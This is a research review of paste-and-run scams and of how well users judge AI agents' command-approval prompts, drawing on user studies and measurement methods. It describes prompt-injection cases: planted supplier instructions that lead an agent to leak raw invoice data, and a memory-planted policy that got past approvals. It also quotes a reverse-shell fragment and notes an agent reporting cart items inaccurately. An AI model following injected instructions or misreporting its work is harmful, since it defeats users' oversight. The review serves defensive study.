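The best-known figure comes from Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025), which found that attackers first got in through paste-and-run scams in 47% of attacks, compared with 35% for phishing and 10% for password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts). The percentages cover July 2024 to June 2025 and include only attacks in notifications from Defender Experts, a Microsoft service that looks for intrusions on customers' systems. The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026)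 presents the 47% as a figure for 2025, but half of the period fell in 2024.

The same Microsoft report also says that 28% of breaches began with phishing or social engineering (tricking people instead of breaking into software). This share can be lower than the 47% of attacks attributed to just one such trick because it covers a different set of cases, the breaches that Microsoft's incident investigators worked on.

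The 47% may also overstate how common the scam is among attacks in general. Microsoft notes that the scam can get past automated defences because a person starts the command. If software stops more of the other attacks before an expert sees them, paste-and-run scams will make up a larger share of the experts' cases than of all attacks.

More recent reports suggest that the scam is still common, though they measure different things. Microsoft (2026), in its 2026 edition covering July 2025 to June 2026, lists ClickFix-style deception among the methods that attackers use heavily to get in. Palmer (2026) reports in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* that the security company ReliaQuest found it was the leading way to deliver malicious software. Patil, Natarajan and Raghavan (2026) described a new campaign that used fake human-verification checks in *TerminalFix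 campaign deploys a reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion*, published in late August.

The 17,000 in The Hacker News' headline refers to web addresses that the security company CTM360 collected. At least one operation kept moving its pages to new hosts, so a few groups could be behind many of the addresses. University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks*, a page of security advice, says that attacks linked to phishing emails quadrupled between May 2024 and May 2025. The starting number was low, since Microsoft first saw the technique between March and June 2024.

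### What share of people paste?

None of these figures shows how likely a person is to run the command. If investigators found that 47 of 100 intrusions began with a pasted command, they would report 47% whether 94 people had seen the scam pages and half of them pasted the command, or 470,000 had seen the pages and one in 10,000 did.

Microsoft describes one group of film-streaming sites that could send tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of visitors a day to scam pages. A paste-and-run page was only one of those scams, and Microsoft doesn't say how many visitors pasted anything. If 100,000 people saw such a page and only 0.1% followed its instructions, the scammers would still have 100 victims. The scammers may know the real rate, because some of their pages report infections back to them.

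Employers could also measure this by sending staff a fake scam with a harmless command and counting how many run it. But published results from such tests are hard to find. Beauceron Security's *Beauceron Launches Industry-First ClickFix Phishing Simulations* advertises drills that record who clicks the link and who then presses the copy button. Pressing "copy" is weak evidence that someone would have run the command, since they might have stopped when an unfamiliar window opened.

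The nearest experiment with a known number of participants involved files rather than commands. *User Profiles* (2025) tested whether people would follow a website's instructions in a way that could give it access to their entire disk. The 38 participants downloaded a questionnaire and sent back their answers. Nineteen of them (50%) did this in the risky way, by downloading a compressed folder and later uploading their answers through a browser feature that asks for permission to open files on the computer.

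With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The other 19 may have avoided the risk by chance, without noticing a danger. Fifteen used an ordinary upload window instead, and four had downloaded the questionnaire another way. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, which gave them a good reason to do what the website asked. Still, half of them completed a sequence that could have exposed their files, despite the browser's permission messages.

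### Did the victims misread the command?

The scam shows that many people will run a command they can't read when the setting looks routine. It is much weaker evidence of how people read commands, because nobody asked the victims to evaluate one. Some probably never looked at the pasted text. Others may have looked, understood nothing and assumed this was normal for a security check. A few may have had doubts but continued because they wanted to see the film. Infection counts can't distinguish these cases, and click counts have the same limitation for approval prompts.

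Reading the text on the page would not always protect the user. In the user study for *Beware EviLLM* (2026), participants worked on two programming tasks with ChatGPT. For some of them, a malicious browser extension changed the code after they copied it and before they pasted it into the answer box. A participant who had checked the original would have had to read the code again after pasting to notice the change. Approval prompts have a similar weakness. Reading one protects the user only if it shows the command that will run, and in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, it did not.

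### Do technical staff do better?

Published comparisons of how often programmers and other people paste these commands are as hard to find as a general paste rate. Scammers do target programmers. The security company SecDef describes advertisements that led to fake documentation for AI programming tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, where visitors found a command to paste into a Mac's terminal (the window for typing shell commands). Rapid7, another security company, investigated a campaign that posed as an installer for Claude.

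SecDef points out that programmers often have access to source code and powerful credentials, so a scammer could profit even if very few of them pasted the command. The scams therefore don't show that programmers are easy to fool.

SecDef tells employees that no legitimate website will ever ask them to open a terminal and paste in a command, and it calls this a rule without exceptions. The rule is sound for pages that check whether a visitor is human, but not for programming tools. The genuine installation pages for many of these tools, including Claude Code's, give readers a command to paste into a terminal. A programmer who followed the rule would have trouble installing the software they need for work, and one who has installed dozens of tools this way has learned that pasting a command is normal.

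Expertise in shell commands may not help much here either. An installation command typically downloads a program from an address and runs it, so any harmful code is in a file the command doesn't show, as with `make clean`. The most useful clue is whether the address belongs to the company that makes the tool, and checking this takes more knowledge of the company than of the shell.

### How does the scam compare with an approval prompt?

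People who fall for a paste-and-run scam and people who approve an AI agent's command both let a command run that they didn't write. The scam's command comes from a criminal, while the agent's comes from a tool that the user chose and that is normally trying to do the task they gave it. The difference is smaller when the agent reads web pages or emails, because an attacker can hide instructions there that lead it to propose a harmful command. The user would then see the attacker's command in a familiar prompt from a tool they trust.

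Approval prompts don't reliably stop such attacks. In a summary of its report, Microsoft (2026) says that its red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to test them) saw the prompts "ignored" and saw attacks get past them through a policy planted in an agent's memory. The summary doesn't make clear whether users or agents ignored the prompts.

People also trust scam pages and agents for different reasons. A scam page seems credible because it imitates a brand or a familiar routine, and the visitor may never have seen that page before. An agent usually earns trust through its earlier commands, which is a better reason but can equally lead the user to treat approving the next command as a formality.

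The largest difference is in what people lose by refusing. Someone who closes a scam page loses nothing, although they may believe they are giving up a film or a document. They also don't need to understand the command to know that refusing is always right, because a genuine check that a visitor is human never requires running one.

Refusing every command from an agent would make the agent useless for most programming work, so users have to tell safe commands from harmful ones. The commands all arrive in identical prompts, so a rule based on where a command appears can't do this for them. People could therefore be very good at avoiding paste-and-run scams and still be poor at judging an agent's requests.

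The scam also takes more effort than an approval prompt, which takes one click. Its victims open a window, paste the text and press Enter, and these steps evidently don't make all of them stop and think. The steps may still put off most visitors, but no one has published a paste rate that would show whether they do. Without that rate, the scam gives a reason to doubt that an extra confirmation step would make users consider a command, but it can't show how much the step would help.

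### Can a warning interrupt the paste?

Software can intervene when someone pastes code. Web browsers have a console where developers can run code inside the page they are viewing. Code pasted there can act with the user's own access to a website, and older scams exploited this. When someone first tries to paste code into the console, Chrome and Firefox show a warning and block the paste until the person types "allow pasting".

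The warning not to paste code you don't understand is sensible for people with no training, who only need to recognise that they can't judge the code. It is less suited to programmers who wrongly believe they understand it. Typing the phrase shows only that someone can follow an instruction, which is what the scam relies on. Measurements of how often the warning changes anyone's mind are hard to find.

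There is some indirect evidence that a similar warning works in Windows Terminal, a program for typing shell commands. Early paste-and-run scams sent people to Terminal or to PowerShell, Microsoft's own shell. Terminal warns users who paste several lines at once, and Microsoft suggests that this "might have deterred" potential victims and led scammers to switch to the Run box. Scammers who receive reports of each infection would notice if the warning was reducing their number of victims, so their switch is some evidence that it did. But Microsoft is guessing at their motive, and they may have preferred the Run box because it is less familiar.

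Some scammers have since gone back to Windows Terminal, so the warning did not make it useless to them. According to Arsen's *ClickFix Attacks*, Microsoft disclosed a campaign in March 2026 that told people to open Terminal. Arsen, which sells security training, says this avoided defences built to watch the Run box and made the task look more like legitimate administrative work.

Other defences don't rely on the user's judgement. The website ScamWatchHQ reports that Apple's macOS can stop these attacks when the user tries to paste. Microsoft advises companies to turn off the Run box for employees who don't need it, and to prevent untrusted websites from using the clipboard. Losing the Run box would hardly affect an accountant, but programmers need a terminal every day and often paste into it, so a company can't protect them in the same way. Programmers would also see a paste warning so often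 that they would stop reading it.

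## Does giving users more information improve their decisions?

A paste warning tells people to be careful but gives them no new information about the command. An approval prompt could include such information, such as the exact file an agent wants to send, the steps that led to the request, or an explanation in plain words. Some of this information helps people refuse actions they should refuse, though people take longer to decide. Explanations have had mixed results, and some make people more confident without making them more accurate.

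### A permitted step in a forbidden workflow

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their main example concerns invoices:

1. A user gives an agent the job of reconciling invoices from suppliers and then reporting to an outside auditor, who may receive "summary totals only".
2. The agent reads a note from a supplier that contains planted instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
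3. The agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Even someone who fully understood the request would have no reason to refuse it, because the problem arose in step 2. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as a request to send money to someone the user has ruled out.

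### Four versions of the same prompt

Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, six of them forbidden, which makes 960 decisions in all. The requests came from email and calendar work, shared documents and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step workflow. For a request like the one about the invoices, the interfaces differ as follows:

- **Short description:** the prompt says briefly what the agent wants to do.
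- **Exact details:** it adds the precise inputs of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Log:** it adds the user's original restriction and everything the agent has done so far, in order. One entry records that the agent selected raw invoice rows.
- **Ledger:** it contains the same facts as the log, but puts the restriction at the top and states the combined consequence just above the buttons. Here it says "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the auditor would receive it. The user can open the log entries behind this statement.

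The ledger does not say whether the request breaks the restriction, so the user still has to decide that.

| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

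Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Participants approved 66 of 120 forbidden requests with the short description and 39 with the log. But the log interface added both the agent's history and the user's restriction. Unless participants saw the restriction somewhere else, those with the simpler prompts could not have known that the auditor was supposed to get only totals. Real users write their own restrictions, so seeing them again might help less, though users can forget what they wrote.

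The log and the ledger differ only in arrangement, so comparing them is cleaner. Participants approved 39 forbidden requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After allowing for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may well help, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The same is true of the estimated 5.1-point gain in comprehension. Participants also decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, and the evidence for this is a little firmer, though the interval only just excludes zero.

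Participants also approved fewer harmless requests as the prompts got longer, from 110 of 120 with the short description to 103 with the ledger, so part of the fall in unsafe approvals could reflect general caution. They approved only two fewer harmless requests with the ledger than with the log, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop of more than five percentage points.

The ledger did not help with every kind of violation:

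| Forbidden requests | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Requests in 12-step workflows | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The groups overlap and are small. In the last one, the violation passes through several intermediate files. For example, an agent might copy salaries into a spreadsheet, summarise the spreadsheet in a document, and put part of the document into slides for a customer. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and propose a diagram or a step-by-step account. However, participants were no worse at these cases than at the others. They approved 23% of them with either interface, close to the ledger's overall rate, so there may have been less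 room to improve on the log here.

### Can the user trust the summary?

The ledger is useful only if its statement of the consequence is true. Separate software records each tool call and its effects, so the ledger doesn't rely on the agent's description of its own work. The software also tracks which files the agent used to make other files. When the agent writes a new file, the software treats it as possibly containing anything the agent drew on.

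This prevents sensitive data from dropping out of the record unnoticed, but it can also make a harmless file look suspicious. For example, a file of totals comes from the raw invoice rows, because the agent has to add them up. The software is supposed to check how the agent derived the file, but a user who reads "built from raw invoice rows" could easily refuse it, even though it contains only totals.

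The experiment with volunteers assumed that every statement was correct. In a separate automated test, the software recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Like people, it needed the history, and it caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with its record of earlier steps but only 16 without it. Users would get no warning about a violation the software missed, and might be less suspicious than if they had no ledger. Hossain and colleagues want a further study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries and measures how many they catch.

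### Explaining the command

Other tools explain the command itself. *RACONTEUR*, from 2024, uses a language model to describe what each part of a shell command does and what an attacker might want from it. Its designers built it for security analysts, who often have to tell a malicious command from a harmless one that looks much like it. They give the example of two commands that both open a connection to another computer. One asks whether a service is running properly. The other contains this:

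`sh <&137 >&137 2>&137`

The number 137 stands for the connection. This part starts a shell that reads commands from the connection and sends its output back over it, so someone at the other end can control the machine.

The students in the user study compared explanations from RACONTEUR and three other models. They said how well each explanation helped them understand the command's details and purpose, and whether it helped them decide if the command was malicious. They generally preferred RACONTEUR's explanations and liked clear formatting and explicit warnings. However, they never had to make a prediction themselves.

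RACONTEUR's designers tested whether its explanations led to correct decisions, but a language model made the decisions. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly classified 81.8% of commands as malicious or harmless using RACONTEUR's explanations, compared with 70.8% using GPT-4's. Much better models have been available for a long time, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but evidence on whether the explanations improve people's decisions is still missing. The students' ratings show that people find such explanations helpful, but they might also find a fluent, incorrect explanation helpful.

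Coding agents have since added explanations to the approval prompt. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a prompt with the description "Run the test suite" above the command `npm test`. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.257 users could also press Ctrl+E at a shell prompt to see a model's explanation of the command. This wording suggests that the company has since removed the feature.

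Some users want more explanation than they get. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a Cursor user asks for a button that would explain every argument, the order of the steps, why the agent wants to run the command and what could go wrong. For now, the user can ask in the chat. The user expects to use the agent more if its commands are easier to understand, but that would be an improvement only if the explanations are correct.

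A correct explanation of a command can still leave out its important effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. An explanation based only on the command can correctly describe it as running a setup script. Describing what the script will change requires reading the file or, as Caper does, running it and reporting the effects.

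### When explanations persuade

Explaining an AI's answers may also fail to improve users' decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction were already more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations made people follow predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The explanations did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and the persuasive ones slowed people's decisions.

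Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer. They assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five groups and showed them AI answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. The table covers four of the groups, and its second column follows from the published figures:

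| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's raw reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Only the arguments for and against lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by more than about a percentage point. The fifth group, which read a summary of the reasoning, accepted 52% of wrong answers. People who read the raw reasoning were as accurate overall as people who read both sides, so Palod and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that only two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who read the raw reasoning accepted more of the right answers, while those who read both sides rejected more of the wrong ones. Someone approving an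 agent's actions would usually prefer to catch more of the wrong ones, because approving a deletion by mistake tends to do more harm than refusing a harmless command.

Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. With an AI's explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers, up from 62.5% when they saw only the answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%, which still left more than half uncorrected.

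The results may differ because explanations of LSAT answers are easier to check. An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text and notice a bad step. The graduates judging physics answers often lacked the knowledge to do this. A user who reads that a command "deletes temporary files" is in a similar position unless the prompt also lists the files. This would explain why people did better with the log, which gave them facts, than one would expect from the research on persuasive explanations. However, nobody has directly compared logs with persuasive explanations.

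### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

Clear presentation can also make people more confident in a wrong judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. The agent's usual display lists every step with summaries and screenshots. In an early session, one participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's record listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

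The researchers then built an interface that lists what a correct answer requires, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent appears to have met. It also lists the agent's assumptions and links each point to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old, too small a difference to mean much with 12 participants. The detailed figures imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

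When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.64. The ticks may be part of the reason, because the interface showed one when the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if that report was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, though an agent with a sensible plan can still carry out steps incorrectly.

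These people were checking finished work and could spend several minutes on it. In the approval experiment, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log. The results may differ because the ledger drew on an independent record, but the tasks also differed.

### Maps of a project

Some of the information users need is about the whole project, not one request. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a map that shows a program's main parts, what each part does and how they depend on each other. The map updates as an agent changes the code and highlights the parts the agent has just changed. Sixteen developers did three programming tasks with an agent. Eight had the map and a chat window, and the other eight had only the chat window.

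Everyone completed the tasks, but the median score on a test about the features they had just built was only 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Each group earned 44 points in total on these questions, but they understood different things. The map group earned 37 points for explaining how parts of the program were related and seven for locating code, while the other group earned 27 and 17. Knowing the relationships could help a developer foresee that a change to one part will break another, but knowing where the code is would be more useful for recognising which file a command is about to overwrite.

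The map may have saved time as the project grew. Developers without it typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it kept a steady pace. Map users also trusted the agent slightly less (17 out of 20 compared with 18), but all eight said they had accepted some changes without really checking them. The study had so few participants, and relied on a language model to mark the test, that Chou and colleagues can't show that the map improved anyone's decisions.

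### What the extra information costs

The approval experiment gives a rough measure of how many unsafe approvals each kind of information prevents and how much time it adds. Exact details prevented 14 of the 66 unsafe approvals and added about seven seconds per decision. The restriction and the log together prevented another 13 but added a further 15 seconds. The ledger saved some of that time, and if its benefit is real, arranging the facts well is the least burdensome improvement for the user. Both the log and the ledger were markedly more tiring to use than the short description.

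The ledger's drawbacks look larger when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are forbidden, and users respond as the volunteers did, at the same median speeds. With short descriptions, a user would approve five or six forbidden requests, refuse about 80 harmless ones, and take about four and a half hours. With the ledger, they would approve two or three forbidden requests, refuse about 140 harmless ones, and take more than nine hours. Few people would keep reading that carefully for nine hours, and the extra facts would help little once they began to skim.

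## How can a study measure whether users understand an action?

Studies of approval often record what people decide without asking what they thought the action would do. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers recorded only clicks, and the survey by Salerno and colleagues recorded only what practitioners said about themselves. Researchers have six main measures to choose from:

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
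|---|---|---|
| Predicting the result | Whether someone can say what the action will do | The question makes people read more carefully than usual, and the researchers' own answer may be wrong |
| Comprehension questions | Whether someone knows particular facts about the action | Multiple-choice options give hints, and scores depend on how researchers treat partly correct answers |
| Approving or denying | What someone would let the agent do | People can decide correctly for a bad reason, or understand an unrequested action and welcome it |
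| Self-rated understanding | How well people think they understand | People can't report what they failed to notice |
| Confidence | Whether people know when they may be wrong | It can be equally high for right and wrong answers |
| Reading time | How long someone spent on the prompt | A slow reader may be careful, confused or distracted |

### Attention and comprehension on Android phones

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) measured users' attention to app permissions separately from their comprehension of them. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop, where they watched the participants install apps on their own phones.

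To measure attention, the researchers waited until a participant had passed the permissions page and then asked what had been on it. Of 24 people, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, which is close to the four out of 24 (17%).

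The researchers measured comprehension in three ways:

- **A quiz:** survey respondents chose what each of three permissions would let an app do. Only 21% of the answers were completely right, and only 2.6% of respondents got all three right. However, 53% of the answers included at least one correct choice, so more lenient marking would have given a much better impression.
- **Free description:** the 25 interviewees explained the permissions of an app they had recently used. On average, 39% of a person's explanations were correct.
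- **A question about one result:** the interviewees said whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 were right, which is no better than guessing.

One interviewee asked what the text-message permission meant and correctly repeated the researchers' explanation. But a moment later, she said that her app, which had this permission, could not send messages. A person can evidently understand the words in a prompt and still fail to predict the consequences.

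Looking at permissions did not guarantee understanding either. Survey respondents who said they had looked got 30.3% of the quiz answers right, compared with 18.6% for the others. Looking may not have caused this difference, since people who read permissions may already know more about phones.

Refusals were also poor evidence of comprehension. In the survey, 56.7% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. Only five of the 25 interviewees (20%) could give details when asked. Two of those five explained permissions very badly, and one of them explained none correctly.

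The researchers also made an error in their answer key. They wrote a question about the camera permission, believing that it did not cover stored photos, then discovered that any app could view and change the photo library without permission, so all four options were correct. A study of agents' actions can avoid such errors by running each action in an isolated copy of the environment and recording what changes.

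### Ratings, confidence and time

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment in which programmers checked an agent's code, participants' confidence was almost useless for identifying missed defects. In the 43 tasks where participants missed a hidden defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%).

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally gave higher ratings did not check more than people who gave lower ones.

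Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Careful checking probably explains part of the difference, but participants who found a defect also had to spend time fixing it. Time is an even less reliable measure of understanding when comparing interfaces. In the experiment with four approval prompts, volunteers took longest with the chronological log but understood more with the ledger, which stated the combined consequence.

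Body measurements did not reliably show whether people had caught a defect. Across all participants, those who caught a defect made fewer eye fixations per minute, but participants who caught one defect and missed another made more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

### Why both approval rates are necessary

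A low unsafe approval rate says little about understanding unless the legitimate approval rate accompanies it, because a person who denies everything approves nothing unsafe. Combining the two rates into a single accuracy figure hides the difference between caution and discernment. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| | Harmful requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Correct decisions |
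|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90 | 40 | 75% |
| Reviewer B | 60 | 10 | 75% |

They are equally accurate, but B lets through four times as many harmful requests. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found this kind of difference between designs for AI advice. Participants had similar overall accuracy, but they required less evidence when the design recommended an answer. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this effect.

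Signal detection theory separates these two qualities. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, it assumes that people act when the evidence passes some threshold. Here, the evidence is whatever makes a request look harmful, and acting means denying it. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie on this scale of evidence, in units of its spread. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

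d′ = z(share of unsafe requests denied) − z(share of benign requests denied)

c = −½ × [z(share of unsafe requests denied) + z(share of benign requests denied)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means someone can't tell the two kinds of request apart. A positive c means they are reluctant to deny, and a negative c means they deny readily. Reviewers A and B both have a d′ of about 1.53, but A's c is −0.51 and B's is 0.51.

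### Sensitivity and bias with four approval prompts

Hossain and colleagues report both approval rates for each of their four interfaces, so it is possible to calculate d′ and c from their data. With the short description, volunteers denied 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of benign ones. The corresponding z values are −0.126 and −1.383:

d′ = −0.126 − (−1.383) ≈ 1.26

c = −½ × (−0.126 − 1.383) ≈ 0.75

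| Interface | Unsafe denied | Benign denied | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with more informative prompts were better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones, and they also denied requests more readily. The formulas can estimate the effect of each change alone. If people with the short description had been as ready to deny as those with the ledger, but no more sensitive, they would have denied about 67% of unsafe requests and 21% of benign ones. If only their sensitivity had improved, they would have denied about 55% and 5%. Greater readiness to deny seems to explain more of the fall in unsafe approvals than greater sensitivity does.

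These figures are approximate because they pool the decisions of 20 people per interface. Pooling cautious and lax reviewers tends to make the group look less sensitive than its members are. Calculating d′ for each person would be better, but each volunteer judged only six unsafe and six benign requests, and anyone who denied all or none of either kind would have an infinite z value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of denials and one to the number of requests. Six denials out of six then become 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

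Sensitivity can also change for reasons other than comprehension. The log and the ledger displayed the user's restriction, and seeing it could improve decisions without making the command any clearer. In Yan's experiment, approving the airport call lowers d′ even for people who understood the prompt and welcomed the call.

Calculating d′ for Anthropic's testers requires knowing how often they denied safe commands. If they denied 1% of safe commands, their d′ would be about 1.2, close to that of the volunteers with short descriptions.

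There is no single best value of c. By the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a reviewer should deny a request when the evidence favours "harmful" over "harmless" by more than this ratio:

(chance that a request is harmless ÷ chance that it is harmful) × (what is at stake in a harmless request ÷ what is at stake in a harmful one)

If half of all requests are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, the ratio is 1 and the best c is 0. If only 1% are harmful, the ratio rises to 99, and the reviewer should deny almost nothing. It falls back to 1 if approving a harmful request is 99 times as bad as denying a harmless one. A study with an even mix of requests therefore can't show whether its participants would be too cautious or too lax in ordinary use.

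### Scoring confidence

The Brier score measures how well stated confidence matches results. For each decision, it squares the difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong:

90% sure and right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

90% sure and wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Researchers average this over all decisions, and lower is better. Someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25.

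In the experiment with four prompts, the average Brier score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues interpret the lower score as better calibration, but a Brier score also falls when people are right more often. Volunteers were right 68.3% of the time with the short description and 80.8% with the ledger. If they had always given their group's accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.216 and 0.155, so most of the improvement comes from better decisions. Both groups scored slightly better than this, so their confidence gave some indication of which decisions were right.

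### What can distort the results

Harmful requests were much more common in the four-prompt experiment and in Yan's than in ordinary use, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people mainly become less willing to report a target, so false alarms fall along with correct detections. That change would raise c without necessarily lowering d′. Nobody has shown that reading commands works like searching X-ray images, but *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets appear in well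 under 1% of real cancer screenings and baggage checks, so laboratory rates can be badly misleading.

Frequent problems may also keep reminding participants to be careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect.

Telling people they are reviewers can have a similar effect, because reviewing becomes their main job. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) found that people performed differently when judging whether messages were phishing than when deciding how to respond to them. Felt and colleagues avoided the problem by advertising their interviews as being about how people choose and use apps, and revealed only at the end that they were security researchers.

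Participants in a scripted task have nothing to lose, didn't choose the goal and don't know the files. They may miss a threat to a folder that its real owner would recognise immediately, or refuse a deletion that the owner would know is harmless. Researchers can check for this by comparing test scores with real behaviour. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues set out to do so by matching people's scores on a phishing task with logs from their own computers.

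More realistic studies usually require more deception. Anthropic's false prompt did no damage in a test environment, but a similar test on someone's own project could frighten them or make them doubt real prompts later. Researchers can reduce these problems by getting participants' consent to receive incomplete information, explaining the deception immediately afterwards and letting people withdraw their data. An ethics board should also review the plan. Yan had no access to one, so that study had no formal review, though participants gave consent and the simulation involved no real accounts.

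### A study that asks for predictions

The missing experiment would test how well people predict what commands will do. It could recruit novices who have never programmed and experts with at least five years of shell experience, and it could run in two parts.

In the first part, each participant would build something small with an agent on an isolated machine, and would see up to 40 harmless prompts and one dangerous one at a random point. The session would stop when they answered the dangerous prompt. The software would hide the prompt while the participant tried to recall its text, then show it again while they explained what the action would have done. Like the Android interviews, this would distinguish people who didn't look at the prompt from people who looked but misunderstood it. The researchers would also record how often participants refused the harmless prompts.

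The second part uses 24 pairs of actions, each with a safe and a dangerous version. Every participant sees one version from each pair, 12 safe and 12 dangerous in total. In half the pairs, the commands differ. For example, one deletes a branch from the user's computer and the other deletes it from the team's server. In the other pairs, the command is identical and only the state differs, as with the safe twins in the test of automated reviewers. Participants see the relevant file or value in half of these cases. In the rest, they don't see it, so the right answer is that they can't tell. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues realised during an early round of their research that "insufficient information" was a valid answer to several questions they had planned to mark right or wrong.

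For each action, participants approve or deny it, write down what it will change and who will receive any data, and state their confidence as a percentage. The researchers run every action beforehand to establish the correct answer. Two markers who don't know the participants' backgrounds then count missed effects separately from imagined ones. Participants lose part of a bonus for approving a dangerous action and a smaller part for refusing a safe one, so they can't keep the full bonus by refusing everything.

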